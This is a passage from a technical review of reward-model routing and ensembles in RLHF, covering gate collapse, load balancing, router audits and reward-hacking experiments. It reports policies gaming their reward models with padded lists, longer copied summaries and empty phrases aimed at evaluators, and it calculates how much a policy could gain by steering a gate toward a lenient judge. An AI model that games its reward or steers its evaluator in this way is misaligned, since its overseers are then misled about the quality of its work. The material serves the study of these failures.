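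One experiment tested the selector on about 400 prompts from *RewardBench 2*, with 50 reward models to choose from. Random choice was right on 78.39% of prompts, the best single reward model on 87.19%, and a perfect selector would have been right on 93.47%. GPT-5.1 as the selector reached 90.44%, about half of the possible gain over the best single model, while the older GPT-4o reached 88.19%. GPT-5.1's improvement over the best single model is larger than BayesianRouter's in the replay, but it amounts to only about 13 prompts, and the pool of reward models was much bigger.

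In training, replacing the selector with a random choice made the policy worse on almost every benchmark. With the selector, a policy based on Qwen3-8B averaged 47.16 across mathematics, code, translation and conversation, up from 29.12 before training. The average was 44.40 with a fixed rule that assigned a suitable reward to each type of task, and 45.85 with GPT-5 as the only judge. Some of the system's lead over single reward models must come from its answer-checking programs, which those models lack.

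With three of the single reward models, the trained policies scored zero on GSM8K, although the starting model had scored 32%. They had learned to write every final answer in the format required by a different mathematics dataset, and the reward models had not penalised this. The zeros resulted from the answer format, so they don't show that the policies had forgotten arithmetic. The policy trained with the selector kept the two formats separate and scored 93.7%.

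The selector relies on publishers' descriptions of their own reward models, a weakness that LASeR and BayesianRouter don't share. *RLAR* calls the risk "readme hacking", after the file that usually contains the description. A publisher could attract more inputs by exaggerating a model's abilities. An honest but outdated description that calls an old model the best available could have the same effect.

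## Measurements of routing in other systems

The published runs of LASeR and BayesianRouter are too short, and include too few utilisation figures, to show how often a reward gate collapses or why. Researchers have measured gates more closely in mixture-of-experts language models, forecasting networks, and services that choose among whole language models. Some of the failures in these systems occur only when the experts are trainable, which frozen reward models are not. Others come from the gate's labels or input and could also affect a reward router.

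### Balancing losses

In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues measured the effect of an unbalanced gate by training a language model with 256 experts, four per token, both with and without loss terms that penalise uneven use. Without the penalties, the busiest expert received about 28% of all tokens, 17.8 times the average of 1.6%. The model's perplexity (lower is better) was 39.8, compared with about 35.6 with balancing. A balanced model with only 32 experts reached 39.7, so the other 224 experts brought no improvement without balancing. Raising the strength of the penalties a hundredfold reduced the busiest expert's load from 1.37 to 1.07 times the average, but perplexity stayed at 35.7.

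Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, used a simpler penalty that later work often adopted:

L_balance = α · N · Σ f_i P_i

N is the number of experts, f_i is the share of a batch's tokens that the gate sends to expert i, and P_i is the average probability that the gate gives to expert i over the batch. The constant α sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a gate over four experts sends 70% of tokens to expert 1 and 10% to each of the others, with average probabilities of 0.55 for expert 1 and 0.15 for each of the others. Multiplying each expert's share by its probability and adding the results gives 0.7 × 0.55 + 3 × 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.43, and multiplying by N = 4 gives 1.72. An even gate would get 1. The shares f_i are counts, so gradient descent can act only on the probabilities P_i. The slope of the penalty with respect to P_i is αNf_i. With α = 0.01, that is 0.028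 for expert 1 and 0.004 for each of the others, so a training step shifts probability away from expert 1. Fedus and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 down to 0.00001 and chose 0.01, which balanced the load quickly without disturbing the main training loss.

The formula contains only totals over the batch, so two gates with the same totals receive the same penalty, even if one sends each token to the most suitable expert and the other chooses at random. In *Taming Sparsely Activated Transformer with Stochastic Experts* (2021), the penalty cut the imbalance in two versions of the Switch design from around 10% to under 0.4%. But the gates' average confidence in their choices stayed low, at about 0.60 when routing whole sentences and 0.55 when routing single tokens. The paper concluded that both gates were still routing at random.

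### Adjustable biases

A balancing loss also competes with the main objective. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) notes that a stronger penalty makes use more uniform but can harm the main task when its gradients work against specialisation. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, dropped the penalty and adjusted the selection directly. Each expert has a bias b_i that starts at zero, and the gate picks the experts with the highest s_i + b_i, where s_i is the ordinary score for the token. After each batch, the biases change by a fixed step u:

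b_i ← b_i + u · sign(c̄ − c_i)

Here c_i is the number of tokens that expert i received, and c̄ is the average over all experts. The bias affects only which experts run. The layer still weights their outputs by the unbiased s_i.

If a token scores 0.62 for expert 1 and 0.60 for expert 2, and u = 0.001, then after 15 batches with expert 1 overloaded and expert 2 underloaded, the biased scores are 0.605 and 0.615, and the token goes to expert 2. A token with scores of 0.80 and 0.40 would not switch until after 200 such batches. The method therefore moves near-ties first, which limits the harm from rerouting as long as the gate's scores are informative. But the biases keep growing until the load is even, so if the inputs favour one expert, the method also moves tokens with large score gaps.

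In a model with a billion parameters, the busiest expert's load was 72% above the average with a balancing loss and 4% above it with biases. Perplexity was also slightly better with biases, at 9.50 compared with 9.56. A model with three billion parameters gave similar results. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese language model, also uses these biases, according to *Binary-Integer-Programming Based Algorithm for Expert Load Balancing in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2025). When Wang, Gao and colleagues changed each bias in proportion to the imbalance, the busiest expert's excess load fell further, from 4.4% to 2.8%, but perplexity rose from 9.50 to 9.53. The rise is tiny, but it gives no reason to think that ever closer balance makes a better model.

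*A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) points out that idle experts leave expensive processors underused. For that reason alone, a developer may balance the load among experts even if the gate's choices become somewhat worse.

According to *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization* (Molodtsov, Miasnikov and Beznosikov, 2026), strong balancing can keep experts from specialising, while pushing them hard to differ can make the gate collapse. Some systems place groups of experts on separate devices and force every token to use all the groups. Each group then trains on a similar mix of tokens, so the load is even but experts in different groups may become near-copies. Molodtsov and colleagues' method penalises uneven use across groups and rewards decisive choices within them. Their seven-billion-parameter model had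 5.6% lower perplexity than a comparable open model and 40% better balance, so developers can sometimes improve perplexity and balance together.

The amount of text over which a developer measures balance also matters. Li distinguishes balancing within a single sequence from balancing over a whole batch. A rule that balances each sequence would spread a sequence entirely about chemistry equally across all the experts, even though there is little reason to do so. Over a large mixed batch, the same gate could send chemistry to a few experts and still use all the experts equally overall.

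### Two experiments on causes

Load figures alone cannot show why a gate rarely selects an option. Xu, Deng and Zeng therefore altered one possible cause of such an option's recovery and compared the results. They trained a six-layer language model on news text, with eight experts per layer, two of them used for each token, and no load balancing. In each middle layer they chose a lightly used expert as the target and the most heavily used one as its rival. They lowered the target's average probability to between 0.5% and 4%, then trained two copies of the model on identical batches.

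One copy trained normally. In the other, the gate's gradients for the target and the rival were both replaced with their average on the news topic where the target had the highest probability. This prevented the gate from learning from that topic which of the two experts was the better choice.

The target counted as recovered once its average probability was at least 5% at two consecutive checks, 64 steps apart. The normal copy took 796 steps on average, with times capped at 1,024. The altered copy took 44 steps longer, with a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 58. When each expert could accept only a limited number of tokens, the delay was 59 steps.

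Xu, Deng and Zeng chose this measure after the runs, although the delay also appeared at three other probability thresholds. The delay was 6% or 7%, so the contrast on one topic helped recovery but was not its main source. The experts were also still learning, which may have contributed. Still, the experiment suggests that a gate returns to a neglected option faster if its training signal shows where that option is better. LASeR and BayesianRouter get no such evidence about a reward model they are not using.

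*Raw-Routed Mixture of Adapters* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) changed the gate's input in networks that forecast time series such as electricity use and weather. In these networks, a large pretrained network turns each window of data into an internal representation, and five small experts make forecasts from it. In the standard design, the gate also takes that representation as input.

When Phan and colleagues let some of the large network's layers train, the standard gate collapsed. Its entropy is 1.61 if it uses all five experts evenly and 0 if it uses only one. The entropy fell to zero in seven of twelve set-ups and stayed below 0.55 in the other five. In one case the collapse took about 40 training steps. Repeated runs settled on different experts, so the gate was not simply finding the best one.

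Phan and colleagues then gave the same gate the raw data, which training does not change, and its entropy stayed between 1.41 and 1.57 in all twelve setups. They trace the collapse to a step in the large network that subtracts each window's average and divides by its spread. After this step, a calm window and a volatile one look much alike, although they may need different experts. Turning the step off raised the entropy to between 0.66 and 1.32. Timer-XL, a network without that step, kept an entropy of about 1.60 for 400 steps while its layers trained, so trainable features alone are not enough to cause collapse.

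Missing information did not always stop a gate from using several experts either. Phan and colleagues' own system normally reads raw data. When they fed its gate a normalised version of that data, the system kept using several experts, but its forecasting error rose by 60% to 88%. Measuring utilisation alone would not have revealed the problem.

They also tried to fix the standard gate with load balancing and four other kinds of remedy, in 720 runs. The best remedy lowered the error by 10.9% but left it 2.7 times as high as with their raw-data system. Very strong balancing raised the error by 67.7%. A penalty can make a gate spread its inputs, but it can't restore information that the gate never receives. A simple linear forecaster had a lower error than the repaired system on all three datasets in the main comparison.

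### Gates that choose between whole language models

Some services use a gate to choose which language model answers a question, usually to save money. These gates resemble reward routers more closely than mixture-of-experts layers do, because the models in the pool are already trained and are not updated when they are chosen.

Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, trained three such gates to choose among four Gemma 4 models of different sizes. A language model graded every answer, and the label for each question was the smallest model whose answer got full marks. The gates, trained on 12,000 questions, were a logistic regression and a small network that both used features such as length and punctuation, and a fine-tuned language model that read the question itself. On 3,000 test questions, the smallest model was the right label 79.3% of the time. The gates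 chose the right label 79.27%, 79.30% and 79.40% of the time, about as often as a rule that always picks the smallest model.

The table gives the results for the logistic regression and a second classifier trained with extra weight on the rarer labels. The last two columns show how often each chose the right model.

| Right model | Share of labels | Ordinary training | Rarer labels weighted up |
|---|---|---|---|
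| Smallest | 79.3% | about 100% | 47.1% |
| Second | 10.0% | 0% | 13.3% |
| Third | 6.5% | 0% | 9.3% |
| Largest | 4.2% | 0% | 54.8% |
| All questions | 100% | 79.3% | 41.6% |

Garg and Sagtani got the same 79.3% when they replaced the features with random numbers and when they shuffled the labels. They attribute the collapse entirely to the unbalanced labels. But the random-number test also suggests that the real features contained very little useful information, and a gate with better features might not have collapsed. A gate that maximises accuracy should pick the second model only if a question's features are at least 8 times as common among questions that need the second model as among questions that need the smallest (79.3/10.0 ≈ 8). The ratio for the largest model is about 19, and question length and punctuation rarely provide strong enough evidence to reach either ratio.

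Reweighting made the gate use all four models, which Garg and Sagtani take as evidence that the task is learnable. The improvement was slight, though. Averaged across the four labels, the reweighted gate found the right model 31% of the time, compared with 25% for a gate that guessed evenly. It did worse than guessing on the second and third models. It often used the three previously ignored models on the wrong questions, and overall accuracy fell by almost half.

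The labels can also be wrong. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the grading model gave full marks to 58.3% of the largest model's answers, although 82.1% of the answers that could be checked automatically chose the correct option. Labels based on those grades would hide much of the largest model's advantage. Garg and Sagtani trained their gates on a different set of questions, so this error does not explain the collapse, but using a language model to label a gate's training data carries a similar risk.

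Commercial routers use several models but often choose among them for poor reasons. Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, audited six commercial routers in 14 settings, on 800 questions from eight categories. They compared each router with a random choice between Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with the odds set to match the router's average cost. No router was more accurate than the random choice, and the worst was 10.5 percentage points less accurate. The closest, which the researchers had fitted on their own training questions, trailed by one point, within the margin of error. The outcome was the same when the random choice was limited to models that the router also had.

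The audit scored routers from −1 to 1 on how well they matched harder questions to stronger models. No router scored above 0.20, which means that when two questions differed in difficulty and went to models of different strength, the harder question went to the stronger model at most 60% of the time. Questions with long answers tended to be harder, yet five of the settings favoured cheaper models for them. Most routers sent nearly all the questions from one benchmark to the same model, even though those questions varied in difficulty. Their choices depended heavily on the type of question and hardly at all on its difficulty.

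Wang, White and colleagues argue that the usual objective, high accuracy at low cost, rewards this behaviour. In a standard formula from test theory, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty d correctly with probability σ(θ − d). Suppose the strong model has ability 2 and the weak one 0. On a question of difficulty 1, using the strong model raises the chance of a correct answer from 27% to 73%. At difficulty 5, the chance rises only from 0.7% to 4.7%, so paying for the strong model gains little on the hardest questions. Long answers cost more but count no more towards accuracy, so the objective also favours using the strong model where answers are short. These gates may therefore have roughly met the objective their developers set.

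The audit also built a router that did respond to difficulty. Its accuracy was no better than that of the random choice, largely because even a good router gains little when one model is nearly as good as the other on all inputs. Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus 5 and cost 96% less.

Altered inputs can also change which model a gate of this kind selects, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *RerouteGuard*.

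### What carries over to reward models

The damage that Shazeer and colleagues measured came largely from experts that had too little training. A frozen reward model will score a response the same way even after a gate has sent it nothing for a thousand batches, although the policy's responses may by then have moved away from the kind of text it was trained to judge. Developers of reward routers therefore have much less reason to force the gate to use every model evenly. When a gate rarely selects a good reward model, they lose the accuracy of its labels during that time.

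Unbalanced labels are a more direct concern. Nguyen and colleagues' baseline gate learned to predict which of four reward models judged a pair best, the same kind of task that Garg and Sagtani set. If one reward model wins most of the time and the prompt gives only weak clues about the exceptions, the gate can maximise its accuracy by always choosing that model. Strong clues can prevent this. In RODOS, the largest dataset had about 14 times as many examples as the smallest, but a gate can still route inputs correctly if the prompts in each dataset have a recognisable format. Routing is harder when the exceptions look like every other input, which could easily be true of the inputs that are best judged by a reward model fitted to a minority's comparisons.

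Features that change during the policy's training matter mainly for LASeR, because its gate reads the policy's embeddings. The gates of BayesianRouter and ArmoRM read features that stay fixed during that training. Even for LASeR, the comparison with the forecasting networks is loose. Its reward models don't read the embeddings, so training cannot reshape them to suit a favoured reward model in the way Phan and colleagues describe. The loss of information is a closer parallel, because LASeR's averaging hides the differences between prompts in a mixed batch. If this contributes to the collapse that Wu and Lu report in LinUCB, more exploration would help less than sorting the prompts or choosing a reward model for each prompt.

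The audit's pessimistic conclusion about routing applies only partly to reward models. General-purpose language models differ mostly in overall ability, whereas the reward models in Wu and Lu's pool have different strengths, so choosing among them by type of question can help. But a gate that has learned to recognise its training sources may have learned little else, which would explain why BayesianRouter's gate lost almost all of its lead on a new benchmark.

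Wu and Lu's accuracy figures also let us calculate how little an even load guarantees. Suppose a batch contains equal numbers of pairs on factuality, mathematics, safety and staying on topic, and a gate assigns them to the four reward models in Wu and Lu's pool.

| Assignment | Load on the four reward models | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Best reward model for each domain | 50%, 25%, 25%, 0% | 91.9% |
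| Best assignment with one domain each | 25% each | 89.7% |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B for everything | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 89.3% |
| Random | 25% each | 85.8% |
| Worst assignment with one domain each | 25% each | 82.1% |

Three of the five assignments have an even load, and their accuracy ranges from 82.1% to 89.7%. Sending every input to GRM-Llama3.2-3B (complete collapse) is 3.5 points more accurate than choosing a model at random. The most accurate assignment never uses Mistral-RM, because that model is not the best in any of the four domains. If the gate's average probabilities match these loads, the load-balancing penalty from Fedus and colleagues, before multiplying by α, is 1.5 for the most accurate assignment and 1 for the least accurate. Training on that penalty would push the gate away from the most accurate assignment but not from the least accurate one.

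## Reward-hacking experiments with ensembles and expert-based reward models

Detecting reward hacking requires training a policy hard against one judge and checking the results with a more trusted judge. Researchers have run this test on ensembles since 2023 and on a reward model with an internal gate in 2026, but not on LASeR or BayesianRouter. The ensemble results matter here because a developer who lets a gate pick one reward model at a time gives up using an ensemble.

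### Proxy and gold rewards

Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced the setup these experiments follow in 2023. A large "gold" reward model stands in for human annotators and labels pairs of responses. The researchers train much smaller reward models on those labels, then optimise a policy against the small models' score, called the proxy reward. The gold model also scores the policy's responses, but those scores don't affect the policy. At first both rewards usually rise. If the gold reward then peaks and falls while the proxy reward keeps rising, the policy has started to exploit errors in the small models.

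Researchers usually plot both rewards against the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from their starting values. They optimize the proxy reward in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n responses to each prompt and the one with the highest proxy reward is selected, so the policy stays the same. The KL divergence is then log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 0.6 for four responses and 8.4 for 12,500. Reinforcement learning, usually with the PPO algorithm, changes the policy and can move it much further.

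The test uses the gold reward as ground truth. If the gold model shares an error with the proxies, both rewards rise when the policy exploits it, so the test cannot detect the exploitation.

### Five reward models against a simulated annotator

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a gold reward model with seven billion parameters and ensembles of five small reward models, mostly with 44 million parameters each. The five models learned from the same labels and differed only in random seed, which set the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the data. Because disagreement rates of about 25% are common among human annotators, they also ran the experiments with 25% of the labels flipped.

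They compared three rules for combining the scores:

mean: R = (R_1 + … + R_k) / k

worst case: R = min(R_1, …, R_k)

uncertainty-weighted: R = mean − λ × variance

The constant λ sets the penalty for disagreement within the ensemble. Suppose five reward models agree about response A, while one of them badly overrates response B.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted (λ = 0.5) |
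|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 4.0 | 1.28 | 0.6 | 0.36 |

The mean ranks B first, and the two cautious rules rank A first.

In best-of-n selection, the ensembles reached a final gold reward up to about 30% higher than single reward models did on average with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with flipped labels. The gold reward never started to fall under the two cautious rules, but with flipped labels it did when the ensemble's scores were averaged.

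Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. The cautious rules reduced it but did not stop it until Coste and colleagues added a small penalty on KL divergence, with a weight of 0.01. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation took a weight of 0.2, which restricted the policy so much that it lowered the final gold reward.

With flipped labels, the variance of the five reward models' scores grew about 2.5-fold while the policy trained on their mean, but by only about 20% under the uncertainty-weighted rule. This suggests that a policy trained on the mean drifts towards responses that some members overrate. Such a member's error counts for a fifth in a mean of five, but it would count in full whenever a gate with hard routing picked that member.

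### Errors that every member shares

Coste and colleagues trained their five reward models from the same pretrained network on the same data. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) asked whether more variety among the models would help. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, with different seeds and samples of text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

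The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs but disagreed on optimised responses. When picking the best of 16 responses, two models with different pretraining chose differently more than half the time.

Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately. For summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n selection by the mean score of five separately pretrained reward models beat the unoptimised policy in 90% of comparisons, compared with 87.3% for five models with the same pretraining and 85.3% for a single model. Under PPO, outright reward hacking was most common with single models and rarest with ensembles of separately pretrained models.

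Eisenstein and colleagues then found five patterns that the policies had picked up from training and that ensembles did not prevent. In a dialogue task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the human comparisons contained lists. After training with an ensemble, roughly half of the policy's responses did. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much longer stretches of the original post. When the reward measured factual accuracy instead, summaries of news articles became shorter and dropped numbers, which is an easy way to avoid mistakes. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these patterns, so the problem could not be detected from their scores.

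The choice of gold reward affected how much reward hacking Eisenstein and colleagues detected. Their main evaluator was a larger T5 trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models. They found more hacking with a second evaluator, a version of Google's PaLM 2 that had not been trained on those comparisons.

Reward models' scores have no natural zero, so the minimum of five scores might always come from whichever model scores everything lowest. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore trained each model to keep the sum of its two scores for a pair of responses near zero. Developers who combine reward models from different publishers can't assume that those models were trained this way.

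### Why adding members stops helping

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves what happens as an ensemble grows. The optimal policy weights responses by e^(R/β), so a response that the proxy overrates by 0.5 gets e^(0.5/β) times too much weight before rescaling. This factor is 2.7 when β is 0.5 and 148 when β is 0.1, so loosening the penalty by lowering β makes the same error far more harmful.

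If a developer draws n reward models independently from one source, such as repeated training runs, and averages their scores, the resulting policy approaches the one that the source's average reward model would produce, with an error that shrinks like 1/√n. The ensemble removes reward hacking in the limit if that average equals the gold reward, but if all the models share a bias, a larger ensemble only reproduces it more exactly. The theorem fits Eisenstein and colleagues' findings, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues, who proved it, ran no ensemble experiments.

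Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out how much of the error survives averaging. If J reward models have errors of variance σ² and average correlation ρ, then

variance of the mean's error = σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

expected disagreement = σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

Disagreement here is the variance of the J scores for one response, which the uncertainty-weighted rule penalises. The formula assumes that the models agree on the general level of scores for a prompt. As ρ rises, the mean's error grows, but the disagreement shrinks, and so does the penalty. Afrin and Shihab also proved that no analysis of the scores alone can detect a shared error. If all the models overrate lists by the same amount, their scores are the same as if lists really were that good, so telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence about quality.

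Measurements on current models suggest that the correlations are high. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) used nine language models from seven families as judges on sentence-inference questions. It reports that the nine together carried about as much information as 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes, and that the panel did not meaningfully beat its best member.

Afrin and Shihab compared six ways of combining five judges on 120 mathematics problems, with 32 candidate answers to each. The mean picked a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, and the other rules for 7.5% to 10.8%, so no rule was clearly better than the mean. Picking a correct candidate whenever there was one would have solved about 37%. Using all five judges instead of one raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points on average and reduced how much the winners' scores were overstated. The model that wrote the answers was right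 on only about 3% of its attempts, so the comparison could easily have missed moderate differences between rules.

### Other model families, known answers and fresh labels

Mixing model families is an obvious next step after mixing seeds, and *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) tried it with a reward that can be computed without knowing the correct answers. An evaluator model receives a solution to a school mathematics problem and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward is the log-probability the evaluator assigns to "Yes". With a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as both policy and evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. In much longer runs, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising, and the solutions filled up with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

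Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the log-probabilities from four evaluators: the policy and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy again collapsed late in training. The policy had learned empty phrases that scored well with most of the evaluators. Because the correct answers were known, this is stronger evidence of reward hacking than a gold reward model can provide.

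Providing a few known answers worked much better than adding evaluators. When Rentschler and Roberts showed a single evaluator the correct answer on 1% of the problems, the late collapse largely disappeared. The form of the reward probably helps, because a log-probability has no lower limit, so a confident "No" on one of those problems can outweigh many small gains elsewhere.

Fresh labels also help, because they cover the responses the policy has recently learned to write. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used Coste and colleagues' gold model and repeated the whole RLHF cycle four times. In each round, the gold model labelled new responses from the latest policy, and a new reward model learned from the labels. Overoptimisation tended to shrink from round to round, and keeping the labels from all rounds helped a great deal. Wolf and colleagues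 also tried taking the mean or the minimum of the scores from successive rounds' reward models. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds with every design they tested.

Protecting against reward hacking can reduce gold reward more than the hacking does. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested a policy objective based on the worst reward function within a set distance of the learned one. Its gold reward peaked at 0.79, compared with 1.20 for ordinary PPO. Their proposed method, which compares the policy with the best possible policy under each plausible reward function, peaked at 1.43. Their worst case is taken over a mathematical set rather than a pool of reward models, so the result doesn't directly apply to the minimum of an ensemble.

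The later work supports Eisenstein and colleagues' more guarded conclusion over Coste and colleagues' optimism. Ensembles delay and reduce reward hacking, but they can't remove errors that their members share.

### UMM-RM: experts that merge before the policy trains

Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, put the experts inside one reward model. In the October 2026 version, they start from a language model already fine-tuned on example answers and make eight copies of certain layers. One copy becomes a shared expert, which processes every token. A gate chooses among the other seven, and the layer's output is

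α E_0(u) + (1 − α) Σ π_e(u) E_e(u)

Here u is the token's internal representation, E_0 is the shared expert, and the π_e are the gate's weights, which sum to one over the chosen experts. Fu and Xue normally set α to 0.75 and let the gate choose two, four or six experts per token. They included the shared expert to steady the score, because they worried that a specialised expert learns from less data and may rely on superficial features, such as length or stock phrases. If the gate keeps choosing that expert for certain inputs, a policy can exploit the weakness.

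After training the model on human comparisons, Fu and Xue merge its eight experts by averaging their parameters. The shared expert keeps its weight of α, and they use 1,000 comparisons to decide how the other seven divide the rest. The result is an ordinary reward model without a gate. It ran as fast as a conventional one, while the unmerged version took 2.4 times as long per batch and an ensemble of four took four times as long.

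In the PPO tests, a reward model based on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 supplied the gold reward. With a conventional reward model based on TinyLlama, the gold reward rose early and then collapsed while the proxy reward kept climbing. With the merged models, the gold reward peaked higher and then declined, but it still ended well above the conventional model's. The merged models that had used four or six experts per token also generally kept the gold reward higher than four-member ensembles did under all three of Coste and colleagues' rules.

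GPT-4.1 nano compared the final policies' responses. The six-expert version won 22.0% of comparisons with the mean ensemble, lost 17.6% and tied the rest. The four-expert version won 11.8% and lost 17.1%, so its higher gold reward did not mean better responses by this measure. One possible reason is that the gold model was trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models, which also hid some of the hacking in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. The reward models were also weak. The six-expert version ranked between 57.6% and 60.8% of pairs correctly on three sets of comparisons, and the conventional TinyLlama model ranked only 44.6% correctly on one of them, which is worse than guessing.

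These results provide little evidence about gates, because the merged model does no routing during PPO. The same is true of the test in which Fu and Xue varied α, the shared expert's weight in the merge, since the reward model was again fixed and the policy had no routing to influence. At an α of 0.1, the proxy reward rose late in training while the gold reward fell, a clear case of reward hacking. The seven specialised experts make up 90% of the merged parameters at that setting, so the result fits Fu and Xue's worry about specialised experts. But more weight on the shared expert did not always help. The final gold reward was highest at 0.5 and lowest at 0.9.

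Fu and Xue ran PPO with unmerged models, whose gates stayed active. Those gates act on every token, including those in the response, so the policy could influence them through what it wrote. With four experts per token, the unmerged model did worse than the merged one, which reached a high gold reward sooner and then held fairly steady. With six, the unmerged model arguably did better, because its gold reward generally kept rising, while the merged model's reached a higher peak but then declined.

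The gate had little effect on the reward in either comparison, because the shared expert held 75% of the weight and a gate that uses six of seven experts leaves out only one. A policy has far more to gain from influencing a gate that selects a single reward model to set the whole score.

### How a policy could influence its judge

In a single-turn conversation, the policy can't influence the choice of reward model if the gate reads only the prompt. In a longer conversation, where the prompt includes earlier turns, the policy could, for example, steer a medical question towards general chat in its first reply, and the gate might then send the second reply to a more lenient reward model. Training would reinforce this only if the first reply got credit for the second one's score, as happens when a developer rewards a whole conversation or a long agent task. The first reply gets no such credit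 when each reply earns only its own reward and the earlier turns come from a fixed dataset.

A response most directly influences which reward model judges it when the gate takes the response as input. How much the response can gain from this depends on whether the gate chooses a judge for each response or for each pair. Suppose reward models P and Q rank all responses alike, but P's scores are two points higher, and a code snippet in a response makes the gate choose P. If the gate chooses separately for each response, adding a snippet can raise the score by two points without making the response better. If one judge scores both responses in a pair, the two-point offset applies to both and doesn't change the difference between their scores.

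Wu and Lu's BayesianRouter chooses one reward model per pair, so a response can't gain just from being sent to a lenient one. It can still gain if the feature that sends the pair to a reward model also raises the score that model gives. Suppose reward model P prefers the response with code in 80% of the pairs where only one has it, and reward model Q does in 50%. A gate that ignored the code and used both equally would label the response with code "better" in 65% of such pairs. A gate that sent 90% of them to P would do so in 77%. Training then makes code more common, which sends more pairs to P. Once nearly every response contains code, having it no longer gives any response an edge, but the gate has in practice collapsed to P, with no change in its routing rule.

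No gradient flows through the gate's choice to the policy, so training can reinforce only what the policy already writes. Even a rare habit may appear often enough to be reinforced. Wu and Lu's main run produced about 160,000 responses, so a habit that occurs in one response in 10,000 would have appeared about 16 times.

Changes in the policy's embeddings can also change which reward model LASeR's gate selects, but the same reward model then scores every response to a given prompt, so no response gets a higher reward by changing the gate's choice. These changes have no built-in tendency to shift the gate toward lenient reward models, except through the gate's training signal.

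A policy could also avoid a strict judge. The uncertainty-based system of Xu, Lu and colleagues sends only unfamiliar pairs to the stronger judge, so responses that resemble the reward model's training data would not reach it. If the reward model overrates some of those responses, training will make them more common.

### Four reward models with independent errors

An idealised case shows how much a policy could gain by choosing its judge. Let each of four reward models give a response its true quality plus an error. The errors are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A policy that could always reach the most favourable judge would receive the largest of the four errors, whose average is

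∫ x · 4 φ(x) Φ(x)³ dx ≈ 1.03

where φ is the normal density and Φ(x) is the probability that an error is below x. By symmetry the smallest of the four errors averages −1.03, and the mean of the four averages 0. The last column of the table supposes that the policy writes four equally good responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

| Rule for scoring | Average error of one response | Average error of the best-scoring of four |
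|---|---|---|
| One judge, picked without regard to the response | 0 | 1.03 |
| Mean of all four judges | 0 | 0.51 |
| Minimum of all four judges | −1.03 | −0.33 |
| Most favourable judge | 1.03 | 1.77 |

Because training depends only on differences between scores, the 1.03 matters when some responses can influence which judge the gate picks and others can't. A response scored by its most favourable judge beats an equally good one scored by a randomly picked judge 80% of the time, because the comparison involves five independent errors, each equally likely to be the highest, and four of them belong to the first response.

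Picking the best of four responses also exploits errors, even without any steering. It adds 0.51 to the average error under the mean and 0.70 under the minimum, so the mean is safer here. Eisenstein and colleagues also found the minimum inferior to their other rules. Coste and colleagues found the minimum safer than the mean when labels were noisy, perhaps because their reward models sometimes made very large errors like the one in the five-score example.

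The maximum gain with a pool of four judges is 1.03. This assumes that the policy can send each response to any judge and has learned which judge favours that response most. The maximum is higher when the policy can choose among more judges. It is 0.56 with two and 1.54 with ten.

Steering gains less when the judges share errors. Suppose part of each error is common to all four judges, so that any two errors have correlation ρ. That part is the same whichever judge the policy reaches, so steering gains only 1.03√(1 − ρ). The other two columns follow from Afrin and Shihab's formulas.

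| Correlation ρ | Gain from reaching the most favourable judge | Standard deviation of the mean's error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.03 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.08 |

When the reward models' errors have a correlation of 0.9, their mean is almost as easy to exploit as a single judge, and the policy gains little by steering the gate. Steering gains the most at a correlation of 0, where averaging removes most of the error. Developers who look for reward models with different flaws, as they should for an ensemble, therefore also increase what the policy can gain if it can influence the gate.

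Afrin and Shihab measured the errors of real four-judge panels and found that the panels were worth about 1.5 independent judges. By their formula, the judges' errors have a correlation of about 0.56, which would leave a steering gain of 0.69. The true correlation may be lower and the gain larger, because they had to use another learned judge as the standard of quality, and any noise in that standard looks like an error that all four judges share.

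### A direct test of steering

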